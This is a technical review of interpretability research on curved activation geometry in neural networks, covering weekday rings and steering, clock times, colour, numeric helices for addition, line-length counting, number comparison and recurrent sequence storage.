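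For weekdays, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, while straight-line distances between the activations had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the output curve. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The 0.99 for weekdays is less impressive than it sounds, because any two loops that pass through the days in order at roughly equal spacing would have a correlation close to 1, whatever lies between the days.

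Next, they steered the model from one day to another in two ways. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the averages for the two days, the usual straight path is

$$(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

The curved path is $s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$, where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two days along the spline and $s$ turns a position into an activation. They tried 50 points along each path for every pair of days. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of some paths unrelated words became more likely than any day.

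The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distances from the fitted output curve along each path. The total was 0.34 for curved paths between weekdays and 0.93 for straight ones. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. For letters and ages, the total for curved paths was also less than half that for straight ones.

They then ran the procedure in reverse. Starting from a path along the output curve, they searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The activations they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the average $R^2$ was 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line.

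### How much of this depends on a curve

These experiments show that steering works better when it passes through the days in order, but they are weaker evidence that the model represents positions between the days. The curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path skips both. A fairer comparison would be with a path made of straight lines from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and Wednesday to Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues steered between neighbouring averages in this way, and the model's outputs also changed smoothly. Between neighbouring days, the curved and straight paths hardly differ.

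The measure of naturalness has a similar weakness. The model's natural outputs form seven clusters, and the researchers drew the curve that joins them. An output halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday counts as natural if it lies on that curve, even if the model rarely produces it on its own.

The jumps along straight paths are also ambiguous. A jump from Monday directly to Thursday looks more like the behaviour of separate directions than of an angle, but it is weak evidence because that path runs so close to the centre of the ring.

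Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the concept they steer and the words the model outputs are the same seven days. This makes the outputs easy to measure, but it leaves open whether the curve describes how the model represents days in general or only how it chooses among seven words at the end.

### Why the layer matters

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering at layer 2. They used the same kind of spline, but mostly with sentences that don't ask for a day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". The seven day names together receive 74% of the next-word probability in the weekday questions, which might force the model to settle on one of them. They receive 2% in the new sentences. The researchers steered by adding the difference between the target point on the curve and the average for the sentence's own day, which left the rest of the activation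 unchanged.

They moved around the ring in equal steps and measured how far the output moved. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the graph looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother line.

The difference comes from the number of layers that remain. At layer 28 there are only a few, and they turn the activation into word scores fairly directly, so a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the scores. After layer 2 there are many, and they can reduce small differences near a day and enlarge differences between days. For example, let $t$ be the position between Wednesday (0) and Thursday (1), and suppose each layer replaces $t$ with $3t^2 - 2t^3$. A point a quarter of the way to Thursday moves to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. Over many layers, the gentle curve produced by the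 first becomes a step. The real layers needn't follow this formula, but Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast grew steadily from layer 3 to layer 31.

The two experiments also changed different things. In the weekday questions, layer 28 at the end of the prompt holds the answer, whereas layer 2 at the day's token holds the day in the question. Steering the day's token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, and never from about layer 22 onward. Steering at the end of the prompt never worked before layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. When Gupta and colleagues steered the day's token at layer 2 on these same questions, the steps reappeared. The smooth result at layer 28 therefore mostly describes the last stage, in which the model turns an answer it has already worked out into probabilities.

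### Seven stable regions

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, using the overall size of the Jacobian, which lists how much each entry of the layer-28 activation changes for a tiny change in each entry of the layer-2 activation. Earlier studies had found that a model's normal activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect on later layers. Sensitivity should therefore be low at the seven days, and also along the arcs between them if the arcs are normal activations too.

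On a grid covering the ring and the space around it, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like spokes. This pattern gave the paper its title, and it fits the cone that Engels and colleagues saw, in which a day can vary in intensity and still be the same day.

The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. For a small step around the ring, the later activation changed 3.7 times as much between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times as much in Mistral, and 1.3 times as much in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For changes in all directions taken together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. So in the two newer models, the regions between days are much more sensitive to movement around the ring, but not much more sensitive in general. In GPT-2 XL, they are almost no more sensitive in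 general.

Steps could arise just because the model's vocabulary has seven separate names for the days. To check, the researchers removed the day names and their variants from the output. The pattern became weaker but kept its seven peaks, and other words in the output changed in the same pattern.

A step-like response still doesn't prove that the early layers store only seven values. A network could store a continuous time and later round it to the nearest day. If so, some inputs should produce activations between the days, and moving an activation there should affect something other than the name of the day. Gupta and colleagues looked for this in three ways.

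### Clock times lie off the ring

A point on the ring between Tuesday and Wednesday would most naturally represent a time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this using activations for sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. Times shifted activations around the ring in the right order, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, early morning and late evening should each have shifted activations by about 20 degrees or more.

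Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

The researchers then tested whether the small shift mattered. They used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation at "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day. On a continuous weekly clock, that would be a change of twelve hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

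This is the strongest evidence against a continuous ring, because it includes a comparison that worked. The model represents and uses the time of day at that token, but keeps it separate from the day of the week. "Late on Wednesday" is then roughly a point for Wednesday plus a separate contribution for lateness, a sum that both accounts allow. The weekday ring does poorly by Chris Olah's criterion that "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

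### Uncertainty moves activations inwards

A position between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and recorded the activation at the full stop.

As the preference between the two days became more even, the activations moved towards the centre. At an even split, their average distance from it was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt committed to one day. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The activations' angle stayed about a fifth of a day's spacing from the nearest day, however uncertain the prompt was. When the prompt favoured the other of the two days, 76 to 95% of activations lined up with that day instead. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including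 percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

The simplest linear account does not predict this result either. If the model activated "Monday" and "Wednesday" at half strength each, the sum would lie at Tuesday's angle, 0.62 of the way from the centre to the ring. The researchers instead found two groups of activations, one near Monday's angle and one near Wednesday's. Each activation seems to represent one day weakly rather than a mix of the two.

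The result is least clear when the two days are neighbours, which is the case that matters most for the ring. The groups then lie too close together to separate cleanly, so it is hard to rule out that some activations fill the arc between them.

### What natural text puts on the ring

Prompts written by researchers might miss whatever normally occupies the space between days, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and examined the rest.

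The activations formed seven separate clusters, one for each day, after the researchers controlled for the preceding text. Before that, the ring looked full because activations for the same day were scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. To test whether the scatter came from the preceding text, the researchers made seven versions of every excerpt that differed only in the final day, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This reduced the scatter to 0.23.

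So the context mostly shifts all seven days together, without rotating the ring. This shared shift accounts for about seven-eighths of the squared scatter, and it supports the assumption, common to both accounts, that the contributions of different features add up.

Every excerpt in the sample ends in the name of a day, so the sample can't show where the model places words such as "weekend" or "midweek", which might lie between days.

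### What seven states leave of the ring

The days are in the right order around the circle, and the experiments on arithmetic show that changing the position on it changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues don't conclude that the circle is an illusion, but their results are evidence against the idea that every point on the fitted curve means something. A structured function can still describe the days, but it has only seven inputs, and its main advantage over a list of seven directions is that it records the days' order.

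The researchers acknowledge several limitations. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so they may be unusually likely to form separate states. Low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of normal activations, because nobody fully understands what causes the insensitive regions. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to the curve they fitted, although they argue that people who steer along such curves would then face the same problem.

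### The same tests on colour

Colour is a better candidate for a continuous ring, since hues have no natural gaps. The same tests would show whether a model represents hue continuously or has separate states for the basic colours.

| Test | Separate colour states | Continuous hue |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for hundreds of shades | Clusters at red, green, blue and so on | A filled ring |
| Sensitivity around the ring | Low at the basic colours, high between them | Roughly even |
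| Early steering from blue halfway to green | Blue or green, with a sudden switch | Turquoise |

The output would have to allow for shades between blue and green, because a model that can only answer "blue" or "green" has to switch at some point, even if its activations vary continuously.

Researchers have run parts of this programme. Bhalla and colleagues sorted Llama's activations for about 900 exact shades into five to ten groups by hue, then moved the activations in small increments from one group's average to the next. The probabilities of seven colour names changed smoothly. When they did the same with temperatures, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" also changed smoothly. These results fit a continuous scale, but Llama's weekdays passed a similar test and still showed steps when tested at an earlier layer. Gupta and colleagues leave the sensitivity test on colour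 to future work.

An image generator allows a finer measurement because it can produce any shade. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) studied the compressed code in which FLUX.1 generates images. They encoded 400 images, each of a single colour, and found that three directions accounted for all the variance among the encodings. One direction ran from dark to light, and the other two held a circle of hues, with stronger colours further from the centre.

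They then located only six hues on the circle, plus black and white, and interpolated the positions of all other colours. To set a colour, they changed the code at step 9 of the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture. Over 51 target colours, the average hue error for plain images was 8 degrees with this method and 24 degrees when they named the colour in the prompt instead. If the generator could produce only the six located hues, the average error for evenly spread targets would have been 15 degrees.

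So positions between the known hues produce the hues between them, even though many steps of computation follow the change. But this test isn't quite equivalent to the weekday test, because the code comes from a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures. Such a network has to keep exact shades, which a language model needs to do much less.

The position of a car is another continuous quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues took the small video model that predicts frames of a car in a valley and moved its activation along the fitted curve from one position to another. The predicted pictures showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the car was blurred or appeared in two places at once, then jumped to the end. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and along the output curve, but they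 calculated the "output" positions from the activations themselves, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The pictures are better evidence, because a separate part of the network produces them and intermediate positions of the car are common in its training data.

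## Numbers: adding, comparing and counting characters

Language models represent numbers on curves, much as they do weekdays and colours. Arithmetic is a good subject for studying how a network uses these curves, because researchers know the right result of every step and can look for it in the activations. Researchers have closely studied three tasks: adding two numbers, counting the characters in a line of text, and picking the larger of two numbers.

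### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%. In GPT-J, the activations for single numbers had two kinds of structure. Part of their variation repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and the direction of greatest variance rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. One formula covers both:

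$$h(a) = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\,\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

The columns of the matrix $C$ are nine fixed directions. With a single period, $h(a)$ traces an ordinary helix, which goes around a circle while moving along an axis. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared axis. This is a structured function of one input, the number $a$, and it spans at most eight dimensions because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. Some of the nine directions also have simple meanings, which fits the linear-feature account. For example, the cosine with period 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so its direction represents evenness.

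To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at the first number in a sum such as $a' + b$ with the helix's point for a different number $a$. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer $a + b$. At the best layer for each method, the true activation for $a$ raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the nine directions of greatest variance by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any arrangement of the numbers.

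The curve also predicts where numbers left out of the fit will fall. The researchers fitted the period-100 circle without the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers still landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is better evidence for a curve than seven weekdays can give, but all the points are whole numbers, so it doesn't show that the model would place 93.5 correctly on the curve.

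The helix is only part of the representation. The nine directions of greatest variance did better than it for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$.

### Addition as turning dials

On a dial, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 15:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
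| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | 42 |

Only the slowest dial distinguishes 42 from 52, but it moves 3.6 degrees per number, so an error of 5 degrees is enough to give the wrong answer. The dial with period 10 moves 36 degrees per number, so the last digit is easy to read from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use dials for this reason. To test this, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's numbers, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

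They called the procedure the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks, and traced it through GPT-J. A few attention heads (the separate units of an attention module), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of their performance.

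The middle step is missing from this account. Adding two vectors doesn't add their angles: the sum of the points at 252 and 180 degrees lies at 216 degrees, which is half the total. To get the full total, a network could use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which requires it to multiply, or it could start from the half-angle and double it, as some small networks do. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the identity but couldn't isolate the calculation. Their evidence is that helices go in and a helix comes out. Even that is weaker for Llama, the best of the three at addition, where the $a + b$ helix had less effect on the answer.

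GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it using these dials. Of its wrong answers, 46% were exactly 10 too small and 28% were exactly 10 too large, and numbers 10 apart have the same position on the three faster dials. Forgetting to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too small, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

### Six months after August

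In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model that represents the twelve months as a ring could instead go halfway around it.

Their main tool was the *interchange intervention*, which copies part of an activation from one prompt into another. Suppose the model keeps the starting month separate from the number of months to add. Copying only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should then produce December, two months after October. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that hold the starting month, the new activation is

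$$h = h_{\text{orig}} + R\,\big(R^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - R^{\top}h_{\text{orig}}\big).$$

This replaces the activation's coordinates in those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Feucht and colleagues found $R$ with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method freezes the model and adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the swaps work as often as possible.

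Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either the starting concept or the number to add at the last token worked over 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points and accuracy for the result reached 100%, so this MLP combines the starting concept and the number to add. But the researchers couldn't reliably find a ring of months, weekdays or hours at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

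They then swapped results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months produced February, and such swaps worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without a swap. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Counting either answer as a success, these swaps worked over 60% of the time. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers after a swap. They would be the same point on a ring of twelve months, so the model can't be using only such a ring at this layer.

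The model's errors are also evidence against rotation. Llama answered every month question correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 55% when the count went past December, which should make no difference on a ring. On many of the questions it got wrong, the model had the right total but failed to convert it to a month. For "twenty months after October", for example, swaps into a sum could give the correct total, 30. Across such questions, 63% of the swaps gave the right total.

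Feucht and colleagues also found part of the mechanism that was missing for GPT-J. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the dial with its own period. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one reading for each number, which gives the kind of product that the trigonometric identity needs. But in ordinary sums, every neuron's readings mixed the two numbers.

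The dials may not hold everything the model uses. To change the model's answers by turning the dials, the researchers had to increase the radius to ten times its normal size. They also studied only one model, and they don't know how it converts 14 to February.

These results are consistent with earlier experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed a model's answer by changing the day's position on the weekday ring. They made those changes at the token for the day. In this example, later layers use the ring at that token to identify the day in the question, and the model then does the calculation on other circles.

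### Counting the characters in a line

Many texts in a language model's training data have lines of fixed width, and to predict them well the model has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the length of the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

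Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions held 95% of the curve's variance. A single direction still predicts the count from the activation with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher who ran only that test would have reported a linear feature.

In a dictionary with 10 million atoms, ten atoms cover this curve. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen for longer lines. Usually two are active at once, and together the ten rebuild all 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. The dictionary describes the count well, but it makes what the model does with the count harder to explain, because a single movement of the curve becomes a long list of interactions between atoms. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".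 They also say they probably couldn't have found the curve without the atoms. Their first attempts used probes for a single direction, and they didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

### How attention compares two curves

At each newline token, the model represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve. Attention compares tokens through dot products between queries and keys, and certain heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate the two curves so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend to the newline when the current line is nearly full. The cosine similarity between count and width directions was at most about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 for matching pairs afterwards.

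In a simple version, counts and widths lie on a circle at one degree per character, and an attention head turns the count forward by 8 degrees. A count of 42 then lines up exactly with a width of 50, and a count of 92 with a width of 100, so the same head can detect a count 8 below the width for every width. A count of 42 and a width of 100 are still 50 degrees apart after the turn, so their dot product is 0.64 instead of 1.

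The model has several such heads with different offsets. One of them gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, but the summed output of three heads distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that representing count and width as lengths along a single direction would be worse, partly because the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 would score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100, although the second line of text is much emptier. This argument has a gap, because activations can also contain a constant. If $i$ is the count and $k$ is the width, the query $(i, 1)$ and the key $(1, -k)$ have the dot product $i - k$, which rises steadily as the line fills up. A straight direction could therefore be used to detect the boundary.

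The better argument is about resolution, or how easily nearby counts can be told apart. If 150 counts are equally spaced along a ray, the activation for the last is 150 times as long as that for the first. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard length, which shrinks these differences. On a curve, all the counts can have similar lengths and still be far apart. But a plain circle doesn't separate nearby counts enough. At one degree per character, two counts that differ by 5 have a cosine similarity of 0.996. If the curve also has a wave that turns 12 degrees per character, their similarity on that wave is only 0.5. The wave separates nearby counts in the same way as the fast dials in addition.

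Bends like these can arise without being useful for a comparison. The researchers simulated 100 points confined to a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve. The weights of the boundary heads are therefore stronger evidence than the shape, because they act on the curves in a specific way that random heads in the same layer do not.

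The researchers also changed the count directly by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another, within the six dimensions of the curve. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing all six dimensions hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a newline than when it was anything else. These interventions show that later layers use the six dimensions, but they don't show how much the curve's bends matter, because swapping averages also changes the position along a straight direction.

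Other parts of the process are closer to the linear account. In the first layer, each counting head writes approximately along one ray, and the curve appears only when several heads' outputs are added. The model then rotates the curve. At the end, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

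### Picking the larger number

Comparing two numbers seems to need less than adding them, because only their order matters. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. (Hindupur also led *Projecting Assumptions*, the study of SAE designs.) The prompts ended in phrases such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", and the model got every pair of different two-digit numbers right. Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison runs mostly on straight directions:

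1. At the first number's token, the model encodes the number $y_1$ along a direction $u$.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies it to the second number's token and writes it along another direction, $v_1$. The second number, $y_2$, already lies along a direction $v_2$ there.
3. The residual stream adds the two, which gives $x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$.
4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
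5. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these partial results into one direction that records which number is larger.

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ don't have to be straight lines, because the linear-feature account only requires a fixed direction. But the two directions must differ, because if $v_1$ and $v_2$ were the same and the functions matched, 99 and 61 would give the same vector sum as 61 and 99. In Qwen, the directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.08.

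The evidence again comes from interchange interventions. One intervention copies only the component along $u$ from a prompt with the pair (99, 61) into a prompt with the pair (12, 61). If the model uses this component, it should now treat the first number as the larger. It does, and it answers "12" rather than "99" because it works out which *position* holds the larger number and then reads the number there. A swap therefore counts as a success if it makes the model name the smaller number. The table gives the IIA over 400 new examples, scored on the first digit of the answer.

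| Part replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, at the first number | 0.940 | – |
| $v_1$ in the head's output | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| $v_2$ | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| $v_1$ and $v_2$, as two swaps | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| The whole activation after layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| The answer's direction in layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

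The plane does nearly as well as the whole activation, although it has only 2 of the 3,584 dimensions. When the second number changes, the plane does better on the complete answer, at 0.940 against 0.115. It carries the number's size without its digits, whereas the whole activation also brings along the old last digit. After a swap from (71, 89) into (71, 52), for example, the model answered "59".

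The score of 0.940 for $u$ needs the most caution, even though it looks like the clearest result. Replacing the *whole* activation at the same token worked only 7% of the time. The whole activation includes the component along $u$, so the rest of it must undo the effect. Swapping only the component along $u$ creates a combination that the model never produces, with the size of 99 and everything else from 12. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that distributed alignment search can find shortcuts of this sort. With 16 training examples, it found a direction that scored perfectly on those examples but 0.688 on new ones. They therefore used 128 examples, and a second run gave almost the same direction. The plane at the second number is safer evidence, because the results of swapping only the plane and swapping the whole activation agree there. The attention head and the neurons that the researchers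 identified also support it.

Twelve neurons, six in each of the two MLPs, do much of the comparing. When the researchers froze these neurons' outputs during a swap in the plane, accuracy fell substantially. Some neurons in layer 14 respond to a particular range of numbers, and others compare the two numbers only within such a range. The model builds its answer from these range-specific responses, even though a single straight boundary in the plane would separate the cases where $y_1$ is larger from those where $y_2$ is. So activations can also allow a linear readout that the next layer does not compute.

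### Three numbers

With three numbers, the model seems to keep a running record. At each number $y_t$ after the first, it computes a flag

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the largest number so far,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For 35, 80 and 62, the flag is 1 at 80 and 0 at 62. At the last token, an attention head in layer 20 gathers the flags and attends to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may search for the most recent flag equal to 1, but leave this step to later work.

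At the third number, the model again gives each number its own direction and adds up the three contributions, and neurons compare them locally. Swaps here rarely changed the answer, so the researchers couldn't use IIA. They measured *position recovery* instead:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{before}}},$$

where $D$ is the score of the answer that the swap should produce minus the score of the original answer, and "source" is the prompt that supplies the new component. A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing. A positive value means that it moved the scores in the right direction, perhaps without changing the answer, so this evidence is weaker than for two numbers.

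Swapping the direction for the second number had little effect at the third number's token, as expected if the model had already compared the first two numbers. By layer 20, swapping two directions at the last token had as much effect as swapping the whole activation.

The researchers claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. The model may also compute the answer in other ways, and finding the maximum is only one kind of comparison.

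### Better circles without better answers

Improving a shape is a more direct test of whether it matters. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its layer 18 representations of starting months and the numbers to add closer to perfect circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Although the training never rewarded correct answers, accuracy on month questions with totals up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. The same approach, with a helix for the character count, reduced the average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training.

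A second experiment makes it unlikely that the circles had been holding the model back. Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, and accuracy on months rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most restored most of the gain. So training towards better circles had also changed something else that mattered more. One candidate is the conversion from total to month, since the original model often had the right total and still gave the wrong month.

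### How often a shape passes every test

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested the gap between presence and use systematically, in the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. For quantities such as digits, carries and sums, they asked four questions about the activation at the equals sign:

- Can one decode the quantity from the activation?
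- Do the activations form a definite shape?
- Does the shape belong to that quantity or to a related one?
- Does changing the activation in the shape's directions change the answer?

The third question matters because quantities in arithmetic determine one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit, 1, comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so what looks like a shape for the last digit may be a shape for 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. If it didn't, they called the shape inherited.

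They examined each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations separately. With unprepared activations, 89% of the combinations passed the first test, which most probing studies would report as a success. Of the 1,330 combinations for which they could answer the third question, 81% had inherited shapes, and only 46 passed all four tests. Where the data clearly favoured one shape, it was always a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number, which refines the earlier helix.

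Models may use more than 3% of their shapes, despite the figure of 46. Each test had a strict threshold, and a quantity that another quantity fully determines will almost always fail the third test. Inherited shapes also changed the answer about as often as the others did. A model can use a shape that researchers have attributed to the wrong quantity. This would have happened with Llama's month questions if anyone had mistaken the circles in layer 18 for a ring of months.

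### What use does to each account

The number experiments weaken the claim that a curved representation implies a curved computation. Qwen represents numbers on a curve but can compare them along straight directions. A supporter of the structured-function account can reply that the helix formula already contains a straight part, the term $a$, and that the model uses this part to compare numbers. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that later layers can use one coordinate of a structured feature without the others.

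This creates a problem for the statistical test that Engels and colleagues proposed. The helix's coordinates all depend on the same number, so they are far from independent, and the test would tend to count the helix as one irreducible feature. But if one later layer uses only the number's size and another uses only whether it is even, there is a good case for counting size and evenness as two features.

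The linear account has the opposite difficulty with addition. It can list the coordinates of the dials as separate directions, but the list leaves out the rule that ties them together, and the 28 neurons in Llama work because that rule holds. For example, the cosine with period 10 has the same value for a last digit of 3 as for a 7, so the model needs the sine as well. It also needs both numbers' angles to find the angle of their sum.

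The contrast between the tasks isn't yet clean because it comes from different models. Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, while Qwen reads it digit by digit, which may affect how each stores numbers. A cleaner experiment would use the same model for both tasks and swap the straight and circular parts separately. Half of a similar experiment has been done on GPT-J, where leaving the straight part out of the helix reduced its effect on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83, so the circles account for most of the effect. If swapping the straight part alone reversed GPT-J's comparisons and swapping the circles did not, the same numbers would serve as structured features in addition and linear features in comparison.

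## Small networks whose hidden variables are known

Researchers who study a model trained on ordinary text have to guess which variables it stores. If they train a small network on artificial data instead, they can know exactly what it needs to store. Two such experiments gave very different results. In one, networks stored information in the length of vectors, which the strong linear hypothesis rules out. In the other, transformers stored probabilities along fixed directions, although a plot of those probabilities forms a fractal.

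### A whole sequence in one vector

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a single vector $h$, which it updates at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a marker, the network had to output the tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input. At the marker, $h$ has to hold one variable per position, each with 30 possible values.

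The linear-feature account suggests that each position has its own subspace, with a direction for each token. The largest networks did work this way, but the smallest used a scheme that the researchers call an *onion representation*. In its simplest form,

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1} e(i_j), \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac12 ,$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $e(i_j)$ is the vector for the token at position $j$. A token has the same direction at every position, and only its length shows where it belongs.

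Let $\gamma$ be 0.4, and let the tokens P and Q have perpendicular vectors $p$ and $q$ of length 1. The sequence Q, P, Q becomes

$$h = q + 0.4\,p + 0.16\,q = 1.16\,q + 0.4\,p .$$

The network decodes it by peeling off one layer at a time:

1. The dot product is larger with $q$ (1.16) than with $p$ (0.4), so the network outputs Q. It then subtracts $q$, which leaves $0.16\,q + 0.4\,p$.
2. Now $p$ is larger, so the network outputs P and subtracts $0.4\,p$.
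3. Only $0.16\,q$ is left, so the last output is Q.

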